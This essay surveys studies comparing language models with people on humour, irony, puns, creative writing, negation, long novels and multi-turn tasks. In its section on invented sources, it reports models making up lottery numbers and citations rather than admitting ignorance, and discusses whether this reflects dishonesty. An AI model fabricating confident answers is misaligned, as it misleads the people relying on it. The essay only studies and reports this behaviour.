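Every week the *New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tests. In one cartoon, people are drinking from enormous mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" In the matching test, a model has to pick this caption out of five, where the other four were written for other cartoons. In the ranking test, it has to pick this caption over a weaker one for the same cartoon. In the explanation test, it has to say why the caption is funny.

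In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave the matching test to different people and got very different results, so how a machine's score compares with human performance depends heavily on which people took the test.

| Who took the matching test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | |
| 21 people with no special experience | 53% | Vural and colleagues |
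| o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 | 83% | Vural and colleagues |
| GPT-4, with a written description of the cartoon | 84.5% | Hessel and colleagues |
| Three people close to the research | 94% | Hessel and colleagues |
| One expert on the contest | 100% | Vural and colleagues |

So o3 scored far above ordinary people but clearly below an expert. The three people who scored 94% included two of the researchers, who had good reason to concentrate and probably knew the magazine's humour well.

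Ranking is a poor test of understanding, because someone can understand two jokes and prefer the less popular one. The expert who scored 100% at matching also picked the finalist from every pair in Hessel's ranking test. But when Vural and colleagues asked the same expert to choose between a caption that public voters had ranked in the top ten and one they had ranked around 1,000th, the expert agreed with the voters only 60% of the time. On a harder version, the expert agreed with them 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

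In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o chose the more popular caption 67% of the time, and 82% after they trained it on the public's votes for 5,580 pairs of captions. Five experts averaged 78% on a smaller set of pairs, and the best of them, the contest's founder Bob Mankoff, scored 85%. The model had learned what this audience liked, which is useful to an editor but is weak evidence that it understood the jokes any better.

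The same problem appeared when Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to choose the funniest of ten cards in nearly 5,000 card-game rounds that people had already played. The models picked the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 19% for choosing the most popular card. Nobody measured how often two people would agree, so these low scores may partly reflect differences in taste. The models' choices also depended on where a card appeared in the list, which is more worrying because position has nothing to do with humour.

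Explanations are the best evidence about understanding. Hessel and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of explanations of cartoon jokes, one by GPT-4 and one by a researcher. The crowdworkers preferred the researcher's 68% of the time. GPT-4's typical mistake was to misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave-dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave and say they are not fans of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation identified the hole as the modern architecture, instead of the cave.

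Later models did better. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists the points that a good explanation of each cartoon must contain. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must say that "weasel" is a common insult for politicians and that the caption plays on the word's other meaning, the animal. The best model, o3, covered 87.5% of the points over about 300 cartoons, although no model got above 60% on a harder subset. The AI model that marked the answers was slightly lenient. The scores show that o3 got most of the jokes, but the researchers did not test people, so the study doesn't show whether o3 got as many as a regular reader of the magazine would.

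All the models in these explanation tests were given a written description of the cartoon. People still had an advantage when models were given the pictures themselves. In *Humor in Pixels* (2025), judges chose among one human and six machine explanations for each of 70 online comics, and preferred the human one for 48.

### Irony and indirect requests

A typical irony test presents a short story that ends with a remark, followed by several possible meanings of that remark. *(RSA)^2* (2025) describes a test set with four options: the literal meaning, the intended meaning, one that reuses words from the remark, and one unrelated to it. A model's wrong answer helps show why it failed. A model that picks the literal meaning has understood the words but missed what the speaker meant, and the language models in this research tended to make that mistake.

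In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of understanding what others think and mean. GPT-4 did significantly better than people at recognising irony and understanding hints, such as a remark that a room is stuffy, meant as a request to open the window. The older GPT-3.5 roughly matched people on hints but did worse on irony. GPT-4 did worse than people at spotting tactless remarks. Further questions suggested that it usually worked out what had happened but tended not to commit to an answer.

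Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models understand indirect answers. For example, "I wore gloves" means no when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" People got about 86% of such items right, and so did GPT-4 when its prompt included worked examples and it reasoned step by step.

Smaller models still have particular trouble with irony. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports scores for three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With a simple prompt, they scored 78% to 80% on indirect speech but only 40% to 55% on irony. When the prompt included an outline of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of how listeners infer what speakers mean, the irony scores rose to between 55% and 73%. The models apparently had some ability to understand irony that the simple prompt did not bring out.

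These tests are easier than real conversation. The stories are short, the relevant facts are all on the page, and the model can infer from the question that there may be a hidden meaning. Someone who reads "Great job, everyone" in an office email may need to know years of office history to tell whether it is sincere.

### Puns with the joke removed

Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns and ruined each in four ways. In a pun about fairy tales having a tendency to "dragon", for example, "dragon" was replaced with "wyvern" (a kind of dragon), "prolong", "brag gone" (which sounds a little like "drag on") or "tick". They then asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun.

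GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the puns in which a word had been replaced by a similar-sounding one. In its best category, replacements such as "prolong", it rejected 59%. The models were right about at least about 80% of ordinary random sentences, so they were not labeling everything a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models reconstructed the original joke and then judged the altered sentence as if it still contained the pun.

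Stock phrasing also misled the models. In an older test set, 171 of 173 sentences with familiar patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", were puns, so a model could score well by recognising the pattern. All seven models did worse on the researchers' new set, in which half the sentences with such patterns were not puns.

This is good evidence that the high scores on older pun tests were inflated, but weaker evidence that the models cannot understand puns. No people took the test of ruined puns for comparison, and a reader who knows the original might also call the "wyvern" version a failed pun, which is close to calling it a pun. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, but *I See What You Did There* (2026) found the same tendency in newer models that work with pictures, and showed that training on examples without puns reduced it.

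### Can machines write good jokes?

Explaining a joke means finding a connection that somebody else has put there, while writing one also requires inventing the connection and hiding it until the right moment. *OpenMic* (2026) suggests that language models are bad at writing jokes because a joke often has to keep two readings open until the punchline, whereas next-word prediction tends to favour the most likely continuation. Models also tend to reveal the connection too early or explain it.

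At first, models' jokes were very repetitive. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were versions of the same 25 jokes. *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) found that models were better at recognising and explaining puns than at writing them.

Yet ordinary readers can find machine humour funny. In 2024 Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave ChatGPT and ordinary people the same tasks, such as inventing a comic meaning for an acronym. Depending on the task, raters found ChatGPT funnier than 63% to 87% of the people. In a second experiment, participants rated its headlines about as funny as those from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper with professional writers.

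Professional comedians were less impressed. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had 20 of them use language models to write material, and many found the results bland. One compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s". The comedians may have been harsher because they knew a machine had written the jokes, but they also needed more than a single funny headline, since a comedian has to fill an hour with material that does not sound like everybody else's.

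### Poems and stories in blind comparisons

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) had GPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and used the first five it produced for each. They asked 1,634 people to say which poems humans had written. People were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated the poems and gave GPT-3.5's poems higher marks overall, but marks were lower when people were told that a machine had written the poems.

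About nine in ten of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, read the machine poems and called them incompetent and banal. His verdict shows how differently a critical reader may judge them, although he knew which poems a machine had written.

In a 2023 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, ten experts on creative writing applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. One test was whether the ending felt natural and earned. Stories from the *New Yorker* passed about 85% of the tests, but those by GPT-4 and Claude passed less than a third.

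Two years later, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon got a very different result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), writers trained in leading creative-writing programmes competed with language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges, 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers, compared the passages in pairs without knowing their source.

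When the models had only instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage about 83% of the time, but ordinary readers did not share this preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the machine's passage about 62% of the time, and ordinary readers favoured it too. Automatic detectors flagged 97% of the earlier machine passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the new ones.

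By 2025 a machine could beat trained writers when expert readers judged the work, at least over a page or so. But the task suited the machine. It was imitating an existing author, so it didn't have to invent a style, and the human writers also had to imitate an author instead of using their own voices. A 450-word passage also doesn't need the sustained plot of a 300-page novel.

### Why experts and ordinary readers disagree

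Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the machine poems partly because their themes were easy to grasp. A T. S. Eliot poem in their test, by contrast, makes fun of the readers of a Boston newspaper that no longer exists. Someone who doesn't know this may think the poem makes no sense because a machine wrote it.

Experience also changes what readers count as a fault. A heart "heavy with unspoken words" may seem good to someone who rarely reads poetry, but an editor has read the phrase hundreds of times. Chakrabarty and colleagues found support for this in their data. Training a model on a single author's work removed many of the clichés that experts had disliked, which helped explain why the experts' preference reversed. Ordinary readers had penalised those clichés less, so they had less reason to change their minds.

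Ordinary readers and experts may therefore both be right, because they were judging different things. Ordinary readers are the better judges of whether a poem will please most people who read it once, but most of them have not read enough poetry to tell whether it adds anything to the poems that already exist. In comparisons of literary translations, experts also preferred the published versions to the machine's, even though the machine's had scored well on the usual measures of accuracy.

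### Did irony come after the literal?

GPT-3.5 could understand hints before it could reliably recognise irony, and the small models of 2025 were much better at indirect speech than at irony. For these weaker models, the order was roughly the one Hinton expected.

Hinton was wrong about how long the gap would be, at least for understanding short texts. Machines passed the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1, a fairly literal reading test, in 2018. GPT-4, released in 2023, did at least as well as ordinary people on a test of irony. Its release came less than eight years after Hinton called irony hard, and two years before the deadline in his common-sense forecast.

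GPT-4 could match people at recognising irony while still trailing crowdworkers on the WinoGrande pronoun problems. This suggests that machines don't have to master literal language before they can recognise irony, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different people and different kinds of question.

His forecast about poetry is harder to judge because he predicted that machines would understand poems as well as people do, while the blind comparisons tested whether machines could write them. PaLM could explain a joke but couldn't tell a good one, and a model can likewise imitate Plath well enough to please a casual reader without being able to explain how one of her poems works.

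## Where do models still fall short of competent speakers?

Language models have also failed at tasks much simpler than explaining a poem. At the end of 2023, several chatbots that could write fluent verse did badly on questions such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The answer is yes, and competent speakers rarely get it wrong. Such errors count against a claim of human level only if current models still make them and people under the same conditions would not.

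### Who deceived whom?

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wrote 40 questions of this kind, with common verbs, three or five named people, and no pronouns or negation. They asked each of seven models every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 native English speakers, who each answered half of the questions three times.

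As a group, the models did no better than guessing. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 83% of its answers correct, and Google's Bard did worse than guessing. The models also answered inconsistently. Bard gave the same answer all three times in only 66% of cases, and even Falcon, the most consistent model, did so in only 83%. People were mostly right and rarely changed their answers.

The scoring favoured the models. When there was no limit on length, an answer with no clear error counted as right even if it never gave the correct answer directly. Google's Gemini still got simple questions wrong. In one text, Franck read to himself, and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. Asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini replied that this was impossible to know, partly because it had no information about John's reading material, when the correct answer is yes. Only 51 of the 400 people got everything right,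 and Dentella and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with those 51, a much higher standard than the average person.

The leading models probably no longer make this kind of mistake. In late 2025, two of the same researchers helped test 25 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on other short questions in four languages. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* that the models were as accurate as the 313 people tested when the answer followed from the literal text.

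The models did much worse when the answer depended on what a speaker implied. In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. More than 88% of people's answers to such questions were no. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer only 11% of the time. Like GPT-5, it mostly kept to strict logic, under which Mary's remark doesn't settle whether Paul gets the money if he doesn't mow.

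Other items called for the opposite inference. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" implies that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry, but people drew that conclusion only 57% of the time. Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, got 97% of the lawn questions right but only 17% of the pizza questions, because it treated every "if" as "only if".

The strict answer about Paul is defensible, since the question is about what is true based on Mary's words, and he could have earned the money by cooking dinner. An old Llama model also beat GPT-5 overall, so the test may measure which reading a model tends to give more than how well it understands. Still, people got the same wording and mostly worked out what Mary meant.

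### Negation

Dentella and colleagues left negation out of their questions because researchers already knew that it caused errors. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger found that Google's BERT would complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". The word "bird" is common in text about robins, and adding "not" did little to change the prediction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. Bigger models were no better, and sometimes worse, until they were trained to follow instructions.

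Some 2026 models still have the problem. The same review cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation and every time when it contained a compound one. That is alarming for anyone who gives such a model a list of prohibitions, but it doesn't show how the leading commercial models behave.

If a medical form lists no allergies, one reader may conclude that the patient has none, and another that nobody knows. Both are legitimate ways to treat missing information. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they shared one default reading of "not" when the prompt left it open. They can therefore choose a legitimate reading that the user didn't intend, which is a subtler error than overlooking the "not".

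People find negation hard too. Many readers take "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" as sound medical advice, although it literally says to ignore every head injury, however trivial.

A single score can also hide how much human ratings vary. *Does Language Model Understand Language?* (Acharjee, Aich and Ali, 2025) asked people and five models how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning. The pairs, in English and Bengali, differed in negation, tense or voice. The ratings of Compound-Beta, which the researchers considered the most balanced model, fell within one standard deviation of the human average for 63% of the pairs. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's would fall within that range for about 68%, only slightly more than Compound-Beta's. Llama 4 Scout, at 31%, was far from human.

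Acharjee and colleagues also fault ChatGPT for drawing a woman in the middle of a game when asked to illustrate "She played chess", but most human illustrators would probably have drawn the same thing.

### Harmless rewording

Someone who understands a question should give the same answer when it is worded differently. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this on 15 models by rewriting 600 instructions as bulleted lists with the same content. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score. Three small or older models kept only 86% to 92%, while GPT-4.1 kept 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing.

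The best models of 2026 also handle clumsy wording well. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compressed the questions in five standard tests, and at one level of compression GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by less than three points on each. A weaker model lost ten points on school mathematics.

Changing the subject matter has a bigger effect. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared formal and scientific versions of the same kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution in every formal case, but scientific wording changed the answers, more for three Claude models than for three GPT models. The change isn't always a fault, because a biologist who reads two conflicting findings has good reason to look for a difference between the experiments, while looking for one would be pointless with two conflicting formulas.

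### Whole novels

Reading a whole book is a harder test, because the evidence for one answer may be spread over hundreds of pages. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims that readers wrote about 67 books, nearly all of them novels from 2023 and 2024. One claim in each pair is true and the other false. In an example on NoCha's website, the claims differ on whether a character in a fantasy novel can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

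Each model received an entire book and judged one claim about it at a time. It scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%. Readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 97.4% of single claims, so they would have got about 95% of pairs right if their errors were independent.

The same models could almost always find one sentence planted in a long text, so they had access to the whole book, but they had trouble combining information from across it. On average, they got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to determine the answer, but only 41.6% when the answer depended on the book as a whole. Their explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right.

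The readers had an advantage, since they had chosen the books and could take their time over them. The models also had instructions to explain their reasoning in a single paragraph before answering, which is very little for a 300-page novel. Later reasoning models can write pages of notes first.

A year later the gap was smaller but still there. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reader can tell if an invented story about a character's earlier life fits the novel. For example, a story in which a character learns to swim as a child would not fit a novel in which she nearly drowns because she never learned. The best systems scored more than 15% below people, and more than 30% below when their reasoning also had to be correct.

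Results on shorter mysteries suggest that this can change quickly. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) tested models on cases from a detective board game, a task much like Sutskever's example of naming the culprit. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of a group of computer science students to the top 14%. They still did worse when the evidence was longer, even when it was far shorter than the models' input limits. The researchers expected the best models to reach the test's ceiling by the end of 2026, so the gap on whole novels is probably smaller now too.

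A good summary of a famous book is weak evidence that a model can read a book, because the model may be able to write the summary from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 well-known books, with and without the text. AI judges usually preferred the summaries made with the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they often preferred the ones written from memory.

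### When a task arrives in pieces

People seldom say everything they want in one message. Laban and Hayashi tested how models perform when users give the details gradually, using tasks on which models already did well. One was a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The researchers split each task into pieces and had a second language model play the user. In the snowball problem, this simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then added at most one fact in each later message.

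If a model is told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, the obvious answer is three hours. If it is then told that 8 melt each hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour, and the right answer is five hours. A model that has already written out the three-hour solution has to abandon it.

The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores, out of 100, for two of the strongest models:

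| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all at once | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces | GPT-4.1, all at once | GPT-4.1, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 68.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 43.8 | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Give commands to other software | 97.8 | 36.3 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Solve a word problem | 90.2 | 64.3 | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 46.2 | 54.6 | 28.6 |
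| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The average drop across all 15 models and six tasks was 39%. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fared no better than the rest. Rewording alone can't explain the drop, because the bulleted lists contained the same pieces and reduced performance very little.

Most of the decline was in reliability, and the models could often still do the tasks. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. The good runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

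Forgetting explained only part of the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when it got all the facts in a list at the start, but 59% when it got them in pieces. Repeating all of them in a final message raised the score only to 77%, apparently because the model's own earlier attempts interfered.

Nobody measured how people would do in these conversations. The models also had no warning that more facts were coming, which a real user would often have given. On the other hand, a model could make several attempts, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one was right. A competent speaker who heard the first question about Jay would ask how many snowballs he needed.

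Models released after early 2025 still had this weakness. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in one. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured losses of at least 31% in its starting models, then closed 75% to 100% of the gap by training them to handle tasks in pieces. If a little extra training can do that, the models probably lacked a habit rather than an ability. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested how assistants use earlier evidence, GPT-5's performance stayed nearly steady as the conversation changed, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got clearly worse. These studies came too early to include the flagship models of November 2026.

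### Is an invented source a failure of language?

A chatbot that cites a nonexistent book has usually handled the language very well. It has understood the request and produced a believable author and title in the right format. Inventing details does count against a model's language skills when it has been given the relevant text. If its summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract doesn't contain, the model has misread the contract or failed to stick to it.

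Other failures come from a lack of knowledge or a lack of honesty, and a test with lottery numbers helps to separate the two. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models got almost none of the winning numbers right for draws before 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer, while other models gave wrong numbers. All the models lacked the knowledge, so ignorance alone cannot explain why only some made up numbers.

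"Honesty" may still be the wrong word, because a liar believes that what he says is false. One way to check is to ask the model in a separate conversation whether its answer is correct. A no means the model had the information it needed to withhold the answer, while a yes makes it more like a person with a false memory. Training encourages guessing in either case. Lists of lottery results seldom contain admissions of ignorance, so a plausible number is a better prediction of the next token, and human raters may prefer a confident answer.

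Invented sources are a serious reason not to rely on a model, but they are weak evidence about whether it understands language. People also misremember quotations, and students guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. A chatbot without a search engine is in a similar position to someone citing from memory. However, most people know when they are guessing, and a scholar who invented references would soon lose readers' trust.

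### Giving people the models' prompts

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers doubt a machine's successes more readily than its failures. A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In one of their examples, a model has to work out whether some glow sticks or the jars meant to hold them "were too big". The same experimental network, given the same sentence, chose the jars after a few steps of computation and the glow sticks, correctly, after more.

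Researchers have disputed whether language models handle sentences with several clauses nested inside each other as well as people do. People had done better than the models at matching the verbs in these sentences to their subjects, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

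In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested people under the same conditions as models by giving them the models' strange prompts. Two of the researchers had earlier found that models judged whether one sentence followed from another about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading instructions. This seemed to show that models did not really read instructions, but that conclusion relied on the untested assumption that people would do worse with bad instructions.

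The new study tested people, giving each person one question without any practice. In the irrelevant condition, the two sentences were separated by a remark unrelated to the task, for example that inflections are annoying and it is a good thing Middle English lost most of them. People ignored the remark and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, the same behavior that had seemed to show a failure to read in models. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for a much smaller model called T0++.

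The misleading condition gave a different result. Suppose a passage says that male rabbits are bucks and females are does, and a second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The answer is yes if the question is whether the two share many words, but no if it is whether the second follows from the first. People answered the question they were given. T0++ and another small model tended to judge whether the sentence followed, regardless of the instruction. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

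Testing models and people under equal conditions overturned half of the earlier verdict and confirmed the other half. The human results were needed to tell which half was wrong.

### What uneven ability does to "human level"

As Beckmann and Queloz warned, success on some questions is a weaker guide to success on others in a model than in a person. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 89% on a story comprehension test in German, compared with 64% for adults and 50% for adolescents, but only 64% in English. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 did only about as well as six-year-olds on 40 specially written stories about false beliefs. Bard scored below chance on the questions about John, Mary and Lucy.

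An average over such results describes no actual speaker, so it makes more sense to say that a model is above most adults at one task and at or below the level of a small child at another. Childish errors have become rarer since 2023, and the remaining problem in stronger models is often reliability. This raises the question of whether to judge a model by its best, average or worst run, which seldom comes up with people because their good and bad days are closer together. Laban and Hayashi's models could look human on one run and hopeless on the next, and someone who asks only once cannot tell which kind they got.
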